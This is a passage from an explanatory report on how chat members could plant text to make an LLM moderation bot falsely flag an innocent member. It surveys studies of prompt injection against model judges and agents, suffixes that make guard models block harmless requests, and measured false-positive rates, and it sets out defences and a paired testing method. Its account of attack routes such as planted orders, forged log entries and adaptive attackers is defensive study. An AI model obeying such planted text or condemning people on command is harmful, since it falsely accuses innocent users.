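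Claude Sonnet 4 and ChatGPT 4o ignored all four commands. Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the last two, and Perplexity followed only the command to disparage the document. That command worked on the most chatbots, with five of the seven giving a harmless document a bad review. Lian and colleagues report whether each attack worked but not how often, although Kimi's answers varied between identical tests.

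Of these studies, this one comes closest to an unjust flag, because the model condemned content that didn't deserve it. But the command was inside the document the model criticized. Cal cannot write inside Ben's messages, so his command would have to change the model's verdict on someone else's text.

### Text that sets off a safety filter

Many services run a separate filter, or guard model, that labels each request safe or unsafe before the main model answers. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tried to make such filters block harmless requests. They started with an openly harmful prompt, then repeatedly replaced or deleted parts of it and kept versions that still triggered the filter. The final text was shorter and no longer looked dangerous to a person.

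Adding about 30 characters of text made Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, block more than 97% of harmless requests. The attacker needed a copy of the model's parameters, which Meta publishes, and a way to get the text into the victim's own requests, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the victim's software or tricking the victim into using a doctored prompt template.

An attacker who could query Llama Guard 3 but not see its parameters blocked 85% of requests by adding text at the end and 51% by adding it at random positions. The rate against GPT-4o was at most 15.5%, and text developed on Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o only 0.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning protects the larger models. But GPT-4o does not reason at length before answering, so its size or training may be a better explanation.

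Two existing defences weakened the attack but made the filters much less accurate. With these defences, the filters caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

An ordinary chat member can't edit another member's requests, so most of this doesn't apply. The exception is a bot that uses a small guard model and shows it the message a member is replying to. That puts Cal's text directly before Ben's, much like the test in which the added text came first, and Zhang and colleagues found that short requests were the easiest to block. But a guard model that labels a whole batch unsafe doesn't identify who is to blame, so the bot's code or a second model would have to pick Ben.

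#### What has changed since

The attack also works with images. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless pictures, such as landscapes and pet photos, too slightly for people to see. A service's guard model then rejected 78 to 84% of requests containing the pictures, whatever text the user had written. The attacker could also steer the model towards a particular accusation, such as violence. Like the strongest text attacks, this one requires the guard model's parameters, so the results apply to open guard models.

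In this attack, the blocked person is innocent but has posted the material himself. If Ben shared such a picture in the Scrabble channel, the log would correctly show that it came from his account, so checking who posted it would not clear him. But the attack affects whoever happens to use the picture, and Shi and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could target a particular person. Several flags for violence on ordinary-looking pictures should make an operator suspect an attack.

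False alarms now have milder consequences in some commercial services. When the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. That figure covers ordinary use, so it doesn't show how the filters respond to text designed to trigger them.

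### How well do current models resist commands?

The best figures come from tests of AI agents, which read web pages, files or email and act for a user. The security company Gray Swan runs competitions in which people try to hijack agents, and reuses the most successful attacks to test other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September, report results on almost the same set of about 1,800 attacks. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

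| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. The two cards are not perfectly comparable, because OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic left out its protections specific to prompt injection. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of planted commands, up from 96.23% for its predecessor.

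The Google figure in the table comes from a competitor. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's defences but covers older models. SecurityWeek reports that one attack, which kept revising its text until it worked, succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email task and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

Models do much worse against attackers that adapt. Anthropic also used an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which had been trained on the same 40 coding tasks used in the test. It made 200 attempts at each task. The attacker succeeded in 9.3% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and a stronger version of the attacker succeeded in 56.9%. Adding probes, which inspect incoming text for planted commands before the model acts on it, cut these rates to 2.1% and 12.8%. Anthropic runs probes in many of its own products, but a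 volunteer's bot that calls the model directly may not have them.

In these coding tests, Anthropic's cybersecurity filter sent most of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Nearly all the successful attacks were on Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Chat about Scrabble will rarely trigger the filter, but a community that discusses hacking could get some of its verdicts from the older model without noticing.

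Another difference between agents and moderators probably favours Cal. An agent summarising a web page can learn to distrust an order to send somebody's files to a stranger, because the order has nothing to do with its task. A moderator's task is to flag members, so if Cal's text gets Ben flagged, the model's answer looks normal.

### Why a low rate still matters

An attacker who fails can try again, which raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. In Anthropic's weaker coding test, 9.3% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 tasks. VentureBeat reports a similar rise for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When that model operated a computer through its screen, without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding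 environment, none of 200 attempts worked. A result in one setting is therefore weak evidence about another, and none of these tests used a chat log.

Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch. Both points apply to Cal if he experiments in the Scrabble channel, but somebody has to look for his failed attempts, and a bot that logs only its flags has no record of the commands it ignored. Cal might also practise on a copy of GlemNL's bot, which is open source. He could run it with the same model and see its verdicts, though he would still have to guess the operator's prompt.

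Attackers also share what works. Akdemir and Levy found that the commands in real CVs were often phrases that had spread online. A text that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is a small risk to one server, but many people may try it on many servers. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

### What nobody seems to have measured

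None of these experiments tested whether one member's text can get a specific other member flagged. The attacks on judges raised the attacker's own score. Raising one applicant's score could push others down a shortlist, but Akdemir and Levy scored each CV separately and did not look for this. Zhang and colleagues got people's requests blocked without getting them accused of anything, and the attacks on agents made the agent take actions that harmed its user. Lu and colleagues' false comments did get harmless posts condemned, but by argument and one post at a time. In Yue and Yao's experiment, an instruction in one question changed the answers to others, much as one member's text might change the verdict on another, but the questions were on mathematics and reading.

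An experiment on chat would need logs in which several named members speak and the target has broken no rule. The researchers would plant text under another member's name and count how often the moderator flagged the target. They would also need to run the same logs without the planted text, because models flag some harmless boasts anyway. Replacing the planted text with an ordinary message from the same member would show whether its content mattered or only the presence of another message.

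The results should separate flags on the target from flags on the attacker and on bystanders. If planting a command gets the attacker flagged nine times out of ten, few people would risk it. A single figure for "attack success" would hide this, along with cases in which the moderator punished everybody. Recording which message the model cited as evidence would also help, because an accusation based on a misread boast is harder to disprove than one based on an invented quotation.

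The researchers would need to test orders, false staff notes and forged entries separately, and report the chance of success both per attempt and per target. They would also need to include logs in which the accusation is true. Otherwise, a moderator could get a perfect score by ignoring everything members say about each other, and it would then ignore Ana when she reports a real threat.

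## How many flagged members are innocent, and how can an operator find out?

An LLM moderator makes some false accusations even when no one attacks it. Researchers have measured these errors far more often than attacks, mostly by comparing models' decisions with past decisions by human moderators. Their results vary widely, but even a small error rate can mean that most of the people a moderator flags are innocent.

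### Accuracy when nobody attacks

Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 Reddit communities. For each community, it judged 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that they had left up. In the median community, it agreed with the moderators on 64% of comments, 83% of its flags were correct, and it caught 40% of the removed comments. Judging by these medians, it flagged roughly 8% of the comments that moderators had left up. Its accuracy was highest on r/movies (81.5%) and lowest on r/askscience (38.5%), where a moderator may need to know the science.

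*LLM-Mod* (2024) describes a smaller test in which GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 46 of 600 rule-abiding posts (7.7%) and caught 62 of 144 violations. One of the wrongly flagged posts mocked the song "He's a Jolly Good Fellow", and the model treated this as hostility towards people who like the song. GPT-4o also missed most violations. According to *MoMoE* (2025), it caught only 38% of them, though 82% of its flags were correct.

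*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) builds a harder test from 13,371 cases in which a Reddit moderator publicly told a member which rule a comment broke. It pairs each of these comments with one from the same discussion that drew no response from the moderators. The model reads a comment and either picks the broken rule from the community's list or answers that the comment broke none. A program that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 57.7% at best and wrongly flagged 28% of the innocent comments.

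The scoring makes GPT-5.2 look worse at catching violations than it is, because naming the wrong rule counts as an error. In one example, the moderator had cited a rule against calling people paid shills. GPT-5.2 reasonably chose the rule about respecting other members, because the comment also insulted a local figure. This problem doesn't affect the 28%, because no moderator had objected to those comments. But Kachwala and colleagues deliberately chose innocent comments that were close to a violation and had few votes, so ordinary chat should produce fewer false accusations.

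Models do better when the question is narrower. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether posts on the social network Bluesky were rude, intolerant or threatening. On posts that the human judges unanimously considered harmless, the models wrongly called 4% to 9% rude and at most 2% intolerant or threatening. The low error rate for threats is encouraging for Ben, whom Cal wants to accuse of making them. But Ben's risk may be higher, because a random sample of posts contains few boasts about destroying someone at Scrabble, and posts on which all the judges agree are easier to classify.

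The test closest to batch moderation used group chat from the gaming platform Roblox. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on conversations of 50 lines. On 2,000 conversations that people had also labelled, the model caught 71% of the unsafe ones, but only 31% of its flags were correct. The researchers then reviewed 440 conversations that it had confidently called unsafe and rejected 118 of the flags (27%), including 41 of the 80 for sexual content. These flags applied to whole conversations, so a bot would still have had to decide which member to blame.

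A good overall score can hide a tendency to flag innocent members. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 90% on standard benchmarks. When the researchers tested moderation criteria separately, the models' errors under one criterion were mostly false positives, which the researchers attribute to an overreaction to surface features of the text.

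### How reliable is the answer key?

All these figures treat human decisions as correct, but human moderators often disagree. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million logged actions from 24 Reddit communities over five years. About one action in seven belonged to a dispute, in which moderators made opposite decisions about the same content. In 87% of disputes, a bot acted first and a person made the final decision, usually restoring what the bot had removed. For example, one keyword filter for racism removed a comment whose author had jokingly called themselves a "europoor". The logs end in November 2022, so these bots predate today's LLM moderators.

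A log records only the disagreements that somebody acted on, but researchers can measure agreement directly by having several people judge the same items independently. Human judges agreed with each other 83% to 92% of the time on whether a Bluesky post was rude, and Chou and colleagues found that the models agreed with the humans about as often. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026) had three game researchers label 100 messages from the streaming site Twitch. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The researchers averaged 0.55 with one another, and a language model averaged 0.53 with them.

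Models do worst on the cases that human moderators disagree about. Alipour and colleagues asked six models to approve or remove comments from their logs. The open model Llama 70B scored 0.61 on undisputed cases and 0.51 on disputed ones. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

The answer key also contains violations that moderators missed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that about 4% of the Reddit comments that moderators left up in 2020 broke norms shared by most large communities. A perfect model would flag those comments, so a researcher who treated every surviving comment as innocent would record a false positive rate of about 4%. Missed violations can explain only a small part of GPT-5.2's 28%, but they could account for about half of GPT-3.5's 8%. An operator measuring a rate near 1% can't rely on removal records and needs people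 to review the test messages.

### Does it help to show the model the conversation?

Context helped GPT-5.2 only slightly. Kachwala and colleagues first gave it just the comment and the community's description and rules, then added the comments leading up to it, the original post, and labels showing who wrote what. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 57.7%, and the share of innocent comments it flagged fell from 31% to 28%. The participant labels contributed 0.4 points, within the margin of error.

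Adding context had unpredictable effects on small models. With the full context, including images, the open model Qwen3-VL-4B wrongly flagged 36% of innocent comments, up from 25%, because it flagged more comments of every kind. In a version of the same model that reasons before answering, the rate fell from 50% to 39%. Earlier research on hate speech also gave mixed results. According to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), adding earlier comments, article titles or similar context raised scores by 2 to 6 points in several studies, while generic background often made no difference or made results worse.

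The PluRule average covers every kind of rule, including those on spam and relevance, but context should matter more for jokes and threats like Ben's.

A moderator knows things about a community that the transcript doesn't contain. *ToxiTwitch* (Ansari, Martin and Mashhadi, 2026) tested whether the small open model Llama-3-8B understood emotes, the images that Twitch viewers use like words. It correctly described 93 of 100 emotes available across Twitch, but could describe only 72 of 318 from one channel and 145 of 736 from another. Over 80% of the emotes in those two channels' comments were the channels' own.

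Past decisions can supply some of this local knowledge. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models that return a choice and a probability instead of written text. They gave each model the five most similar past decisions from the same community. In six large Reddit communities, this raised the accuracy of the better model, Jev, from 52.7% to 65.1%. The examples helped Jev pick the right rule for guilty comments, but it still cleared only 68% of innocent comments, the same share as before. The other model, Laya, got slightly worse.

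Most of Cal's ways of framing Ben work only if the model reads other members' text. Under attack, reading that text could therefore do more harm than a three-point gain in ordinary conditions is worth. None of these studies measured both the gain and the harm.

### Why a low error rate can still accuse many people

Researchers often test models on collections in which half the messages break a rule, but the share is much smaller in real communities. *SLM-Mod* (2024) notes that moderators typically remove fewer than 10% of comments. Fuchs and colleagues used a model that classified 2.4% of 20 million Twitch messages as toxic. Chou and colleagues found that only 261 of 4.3 million Bluesky posts had official labels for rudeness, intolerance or threats, though Bluesky must have missed many others.

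Suppose a community writes 100,000 messages, of which 500 break a rule. A moderator that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages produces 400 correct flags and 995 wrong ones. Its precision is 400 divided by 1,395, or 29%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% leaves about 100 wrong flags and raises precision to 80%. Catching every violation with the 1% rate unchanged would raise precision only to 33%.

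The table shows how precision depends on the share of messages that break a rule, assuming that the moderator always catches 80% of them.

| Violations per 100,000 messages | Correct flags | Precision with a 1% false positive rate | Precision with a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 4% | 29% |
| 500 | 400 | 29% | 80% |
| 2,400 | 1,920 | 66% | 95% |

The same model is therefore least precise in the best-behaved communities, where nearly every comment is harmless. The GPT-3.5 moderator that Kumar and colleagues tested had 83% precision when half the comments were violations. In the community with 500 violations, its precision would be about 2%.

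The share of innocent people among flagged members can be even higher than the share of wrong flags. Suppose 1,000 members write 100 messages each, and 50 of them write all 500 violations. The moderator will flag nearly all of those 50. With a 1% false positive rate, each of the other 950 members has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63. About 600 innocent members will be flagged, making up 92% of all flagged members, although only 71% of the flags are wrong. With a rate of 0.1%, about 90 innocent members will be flagged, which is still 64% of all flagged members.

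In practice, errors aren't spread evenly across members. Claude Haiku's bias against comments full of "you" suggests that members who argue a lot would be wrongly flagged more often than others. With errors concentrated this way, fewer innocent people would be flagged, but some would be accused repeatedly.

#### Adding an attacker

Suppose Cal makes 20 attempts to get Ben flagged, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so Ben has an 88% chance of at least one false flag. On average, Cal will cause two, which raises the number of wrong flags from 995 to 997 and the false positive rate from 1% to about 1.002%. Both extra flags fall on Ben, but an operator who watches only the overall false positive rate will not notice them.

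The 10% chance per attempt is an assumption. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 18%, and at 0.1% it is 2%. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If Cal keeps posting the same text and the model always reacts the same way, 20 attempts are little better than one. If he learns from his failures, his chances are better than calculated.

### Checking a sample of flags

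The easiest way to estimate precision is to have people judge a random sample of recent flags. If 29 of 100 flags turn out to be correct, the true precision probably lies between about 20% and 39%. Reviewers should decide before they see the model's explanation, and the sample should include some unflagged messages so that reviewers can't assume guilt. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* similarly did not tell its human judges that software had flagged the comments. The judges confirmed only about one flag in five, partly because the researchers had set the software to miss as little as possible.

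Missed violations are harder to estimate. In the example community, the moderator misses 100 violations among roughly 98,600 unflagged messages, so a reviewer would read about 1,000 messages, on average, to find one. Member reports can help, but they cover only what people noticed and cared enough to report.

A random sample will rarely reveal an attack, because 100 flags drawn from about 1,400 will probably include neither of the two that Cal caused.

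### A paired test for planted text

No one seems to have published an experiment that settles how well planted text works in chat, but an operator can run a small one. The operator makes pairs of logs that differ only in what the attacker changes, with an innocent target in both. The effect of the planted text is the difference in how often the moderator flags the target between the two versions.

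The operator can start with stretches of real chat, with the names changed, and add some boasts and quarrels that a moderator might misread. Two people should independently judge whether the target in each log is innocent, and the operator should drop any log on which they disagree. Posting the messages in a private test server is best, because pasting them straight into the prompt skips the code that handles names, line breaks and edits, and some attacks depend on that code.

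Suppose the operator runs 300 pairs. The moderator flags the target in 21 of the logs with planted text and in 6 of the logs without it, a difference of 5 percentage points. It flags 5 targets in both versions, which leaves 16 flagged only with the planted text and 1 flagged only without it. If the planted text had no effect, those 17 cases would split roughly evenly. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 1 would happen by chance about 3 times in 10,000.

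The pairs matter because some logs are more likely to produce flags than others. An operator who compared two unrelated sets of logs could mistake the effect of a heated evening for that of an attack. Mazzoni and Failla faced a similar problem when estimating the uncertainty of their PluRule results, so they resampled whole pairs, keeping each guilty comment with the innocent comment from the same discussion.

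#### What to report separately

The operator should run the test separately for each of the six routes. A moderator that ignores every planted order but accepts 15% of forged entries would look fairly safe on average, but an attacker would use only forged entries. The control should also suit the route. For baiting, one version keeps Cal's provocation and the other omits it, as if he had deleted it. For a false report, the control is a neutral report about the same message. If members can ask the bot to reconsider, the operator should also test false objections after a "harmless" verdict, because these reversed most of the correct verdicts in the smearing experiment.

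To test for errors caused by quoted abuse, an operator needs separate pairs of chat logs with no attacker. In one version, Ana reports a threat by repeating its words, and in the other she reports the threat without quoting it. She is innocent in both, so any extra flags in the first version show how much quoting raises the risk of a false flag.

The operator should also test the moderator on logs that contain genuine threats and truthful reports of them, and count how many it misses.

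#### Repeated runs and model updates

A model may give different answers to the same log, so one run per log can miss an attack that works a third of the time. Running each log five times gives a better estimate of how often the planted text works on that log. But the five results are not independent, since they share the same words, names and quarrel, so an operator who runs 60 logs five times each should count them as 60 logs, each with a success rate, rather than as 300 tests.

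The operator should also repeat the test whenever the model changes. Kumar and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 on the same prompts and comments. Median precision rose from 75% to 83%, while the share of violations caught fell from 63% to 40%. A community that tested the March version would have had outdated results within months, even though its own settings had not changed.

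### How many tests are enough?

An operator who sees no successful attacks still can't conclude that the success rate is zero. By the rule of three, if none of *n* independent trials produces a false flag against the target, the true rate of such flags is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

The rule estimates how high the failure rate could be before a clean test became very unlikely. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

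If a moderator has no failures in 3,000 independent trials, its failure rate is probably no higher than 0.1%. A volunteer is more likely to manage 100 trials, which would give a limit of 3% if none failed. At 3% per attempt, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once, so 100 trials without a failure can't rule out a serious risk to a member with a persistent enemy. Each of the six routes also needs its own trials, because an operator can learn almost nothing about forged entries from a thousand failed attempts to give the moderator orders.

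### Why real attackers can do better than the test suggests

The rule of three assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test, but an attacker can drop wordings that fail, change those that nearly work, and wait until the chat is already angry.

A test measures the average success rate of the texts the operator wrote, but an attacker needs only the best one. Suppose the operator tries 50 planted texts, of which 49 never work and one works half the time. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds the one good text succeeds half the time he uses it.

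In Anthropic's tests of AI agents, an automated attacker trained on the test's own tasks succeeded far more often than attacks reused from competitions, though the two kinds of attack were also tested on different tasks.

If the operator keeps rewriting the prompt until every text in the test fails, the prompt may work against those 50 texts and little else. Setting some texts aside until the prompt is final lets the operator check whether the improvement carries over to wordings they did not have in mind.

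The operator can also have a person attack the test server for an hour or two and record how many attempts it takes to get the target flagged. The tester should have only the access that Cal has, but be free to change tactics after each failure. One tester's failure is weak evidence of safety, because a member with a grudge may spend weeks trying. A success is much more informative, since it reveals a text that works and the route it used.

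## Which changes to the system prevent false accusations?

If a test turns up a text that gets Ben flagged, the operator can add a warning about it to the prompt, but the next attacker will use different words. Changes to the code around the model last longer, because nothing Cal writes can make a program misreport who sent a message.

### Keeping reliable records

Discord gives every account and message an identifier that members cannot change. A bot can use these to number the messages, keep its own table of which account sent each one, and show the model neutral labels such as "member 2" instead of display names. If Cal renames himself Ben, his label stays the same. People refer to each other by name in chat, so the prompt also needs a list of who goes by which name, which the code should build from Discord's records. The list can include each member's role, so the model can see when an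 apparent staff note came from an ordinary member. This adds a few dozen words to the prompt.

To deal with edited questions, the bot has to save each message as it arrives, because Discord does not supply the earlier wording. The bot can then judge Ben's answer against the question as it stood when he answered. Saved copies also preserve a question that Cal deletes after baiting Ben, provided he asked it in a channel the bot reads. This reduces members' privacy, since the bot keeps words they believe they have removed. Erasing the copies after a few weeks lessens the problem, but an attacker can then wait until the copies are gone before editing or deleting the question.

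These records depend on a platform that can read its own messages. In an end-to-end encrypted chat it can't, so if Cal reports a message from Ben, the platform has to rely on Cal for what it said. Message franking, which Facebook introduced for encrypted Messenger conversations in 2016, solves this problem. Ben's app computes a short code from his message and a random key. It sends the key inside the encrypted message and the code outside it, where Facebook can see it. Facebook can't work out the message from the code. It adds a stamp, which only it can produce, covering the code, the sender, the recipient and the time.

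If Cal reports the message, his app sends Facebook the text, the key, the code and the stamp. Facebook recomputes the code from the text and the key, then checks its own stamp. Cal cannot substitute a different text, because he would need a key that produces the same code from the new text, and finding one is computationally infeasible.

Franking therefore exposes invented quotations in private messages, which a public channel's log doesn't cover. But it doesn't reveal omitted messages. Cal can report Ben's "I'll murder you" without the question Cal had asked about the blank tile, and Ben's message will pass every check.

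### Laying out the transcript

A forged log entry usually relies on a line break inside Cal's message. Escaping substitutes harmless codes for characters that have a special function in the layout, so everything Cal typed stays on one line inside one pair of quotation marks. Most programming languages do this automatically when they write text in the common JSON format. *StruQ* (2024) describes a defence against prompt injection that similarly filters its reserved markers out of the user's text.

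Escaping guarantees that a program reading the transcript will find one message by Cal, but a language model doesn't read that strictly. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Meta-SecAlign* that imitation markers can fool a model even when the software keeps every message inside its own section. Ye and colleagues found the same weakness when they looked inside models. Escaping is still worth doing because it takes almost no effort and removes the easiest forgeries.

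Another approach is to mark the untrusted text throughout. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of doing this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. In datamarking, the code replaces every space in the untrusted text with an unusual character and tells the model to take no instructions from text marked this way. In encoding, the code converts the text into a format such as base64, which a capable model can decode.

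Hines and colleagues tested planted text that told the model to forget its task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 was summarising documents, datamarking cut the attack's success rate from about 50% to 3%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 noticeably worse at four ordinary language tests, while datamarking did not. Markers placed only at the start and end of the text halved the success rate, but Hines and colleagues advise against relying on them because an attacker who learns the markers can type them.

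The models in that study are old and the attack was crude. Google's tests in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* suggest that spotlighting works mainly by breaking up the words that trigger the model to obey. If so, it should help against planted instructions but do little against a false story about Ben.

Using the same mark for the whole transcript also doesn't separate Cal's messages from Ben's. The code could instead give each account its own random mark and repeat it between the words of that account's messages. A forged entry inside Cal's message would then carry Cal's mark throughout. Hines and colleagues recommend random marks to stop attackers from guessing them. The chance of guessing a five-character mark drawn from 20 possible characters is 1 in 20⁵, or 1 in 3.2 million. Giving each member a separate mark seems to be untested, and it would make the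 prompt longer.

### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Developers can also train a model to separate instructions from data. *StruQ* does this with examples that contain an instruction in the data section and a correct answer that ignores it. *SecAlign* (2024) adds a wrong answer to each example, so that the model learns from the contrast. If *y*₁ is the answer to the operator's request and *y*₂ is the answer that obeys the planted instruction, training minimises

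−log σ( β [ log( π(*y*₁) / π₀(*y*₁) ) − log( π(*y*₂) / π₀(*y*₂) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls when the right answer becomes more likely than it was under the original model, or the wrong one less likely.

*SecAlign* reports that this training method cut the success rates of the strongest attacks from 89% to 1% and from 97% to 8%. Chen and colleagues later found that it also lowered the share of ordinary tool-using tasks that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed, from 59.8% to 6.2%. The training examples had always put the planted instruction at the end, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own. Chen and colleagues moved about half of the planted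 instructions to the beginning and used the model's own answers as training material. The resulting model did as well as the original on most tests, and planted instructions in ordinary text tasks succeeded 4.0% of the time, down from 99.7%.

On the same test, planted instructions succeeded 52.6% of the time against GPT-5 and 74.6% against Gemini 3 Pro, although both models resisted nearly all attacks in most of the agent tests. Moderation is a text task, so the low attack success rates companies publish for agents may understate the risk to an LLM moderator.

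The trained model also got better at rewording imperative sentences without carrying them out, succeeding 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original. That should help with chat, where people often tell each other what to do. But the training covers only instructions, not lies. Chen and colleagues also did not test several planted messages that reinforce one another, which is what Cal and his friends would write. Few volunteers could train a model themselves, though they could run one of the two that Chen and colleagues have released.

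### Judging one message at a time

If a model ranks job applicants by reading all their CVs together, one applicant can hide an instruction in their CV to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a separate copy of the model read each CV and return only a score or a few fixed facts, and that ordinary code combine the results. An applicant can still inflate their own score but can't change anyone else's.

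A moderator can work the same way. Each prompt contains one numbered message to judge, with some of the conversation as background, and the model may answer only whether that message breaks a rule. A forged entry or an order in Cal's message cannot get Ben flagged when the model is judging Cal's message, just as it could not if the bot showed the model no other messages.

Cal's text can still affect the verdict on Ben when it is included as context for Ben's message. The operator can limit this by including only messages that came before Ben's. If Cal reacts to "You're next" by claiming that Ben threatened him yesterday, the model won't read that claim when it judges Ben's message. Cal would have to make his accusation first and wait for Ben to boast again. But the restriction also removes Ana's later remark that Ben was talking about Scrabble.

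The main drawback of judging each message separately, with the rest of its batch as background, is that the model has to process more text. For a batch of 25 messages, it reads all of them 25 times instead of once.

### Checking the quotation

The operator can require the model to support every flag with a message number, the label of the member who wrote the message, and an exact quotation. Ordinary code then checks that the message exists, that the label matches the account that sent it, and that the message contains the quoted words. This check takes only a few lines of code, and nothing Cal writes can alter the table it uses. It rejects flags based on forged entries or on invented quotations that the model cites as Ben's own words.

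*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes rules for such a check that a chat bot could copy. A quotation counts only if it is one unbroken stretch of the cited passage and has at least two words and eight characters. The code converts curly quotation marks and long dashes to plain ones before comparing, and it ignores differences in spacing. "You're next" would qualify, with eleven characters and the minimum two words.

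Even an unbroken quotation can mislead if it leaves out the rest of the message. For example, "I'm going to hurt you" appears word for word in "I never said I'm going to hurt you". The code should therefore attach the whole message to the flag for whoever reads it.

Some models often misquote their sources. In *VetScore* (2026), a test on veterinary questions, 93% of the excerpts from Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the source exactly, compared with 42% from Mistral Small 4. Most mismatches were faithful paraphrases or differences in formatting, but Mistral fabricated more than 14% of its excerpts. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) checked 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals, and 90% passed. Some genuine quotations failed because the database had escaped every quotation mark with a backslash. A bot should therefore undo its escaping before it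 compares quotations with the chat log.

A failed check does not prove that the accused member is innocent. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which applied a similar check to numbers in papers written by AI, recommends letting code certify what it can and passing the rest to people. A moderation bot that followed this advice would not penalize the member automatically, but it might send a note to the staff. The bot should not just ask the model to try again. If the code has rejected Cal's forged threat, the model may quote "You're next" on its second attempt, and that will pass because Ben really wrote it.

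A genuine quotation may also not prove the accusation. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models to answer medical questions and back every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Most of the other quotations supported part of the claim. Likewise, "You're next" shows that Ben said something that sounds like a threat, but not that he meant it as one.

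### Running the case again

A counterfactual re-run shows whether a flag depends on what other members wrote. The code removes or alters their text, re-runs the model on the case and compares the verdicts. If the model no longer flags Ben after the code removes Cal's messages, those messages helped cause the original flag, whatever reason the model gave.

Most research on testing whether a piece of text drives a model's decision concerns AI agents. *CausalArmor* (2026) leaves out one stretch of text at a time to measure how much each one influences the agent. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites outside text to keep its information but remove its power to direct the agent, then blocks any action the agent no longer takes. No standard attack succeeded in *AttriGuard*'s tests, but the agents lost about 3% of their ordinary performance and processed about twice as much text.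 Attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten many published ones, so results against standard attacks are weak evidence that the method would stop a determined member.

He and colleagues exclude two situations, and moderation resembles both. One is an attack that changes only what the model writes, such as a biased review of a paper, and the other is a task in which the user allows outside text to settle the outcome. A moderator's verdict has to depend on what members wrote, so a flag that disappears in the re-run may still be correct. Suppose Ana tells Cal never to come to her house again, and he answers "See you tonight". Without Ana's message, his reply looks friendly. A flag that disappears is therefore a reason for a person to read the case.

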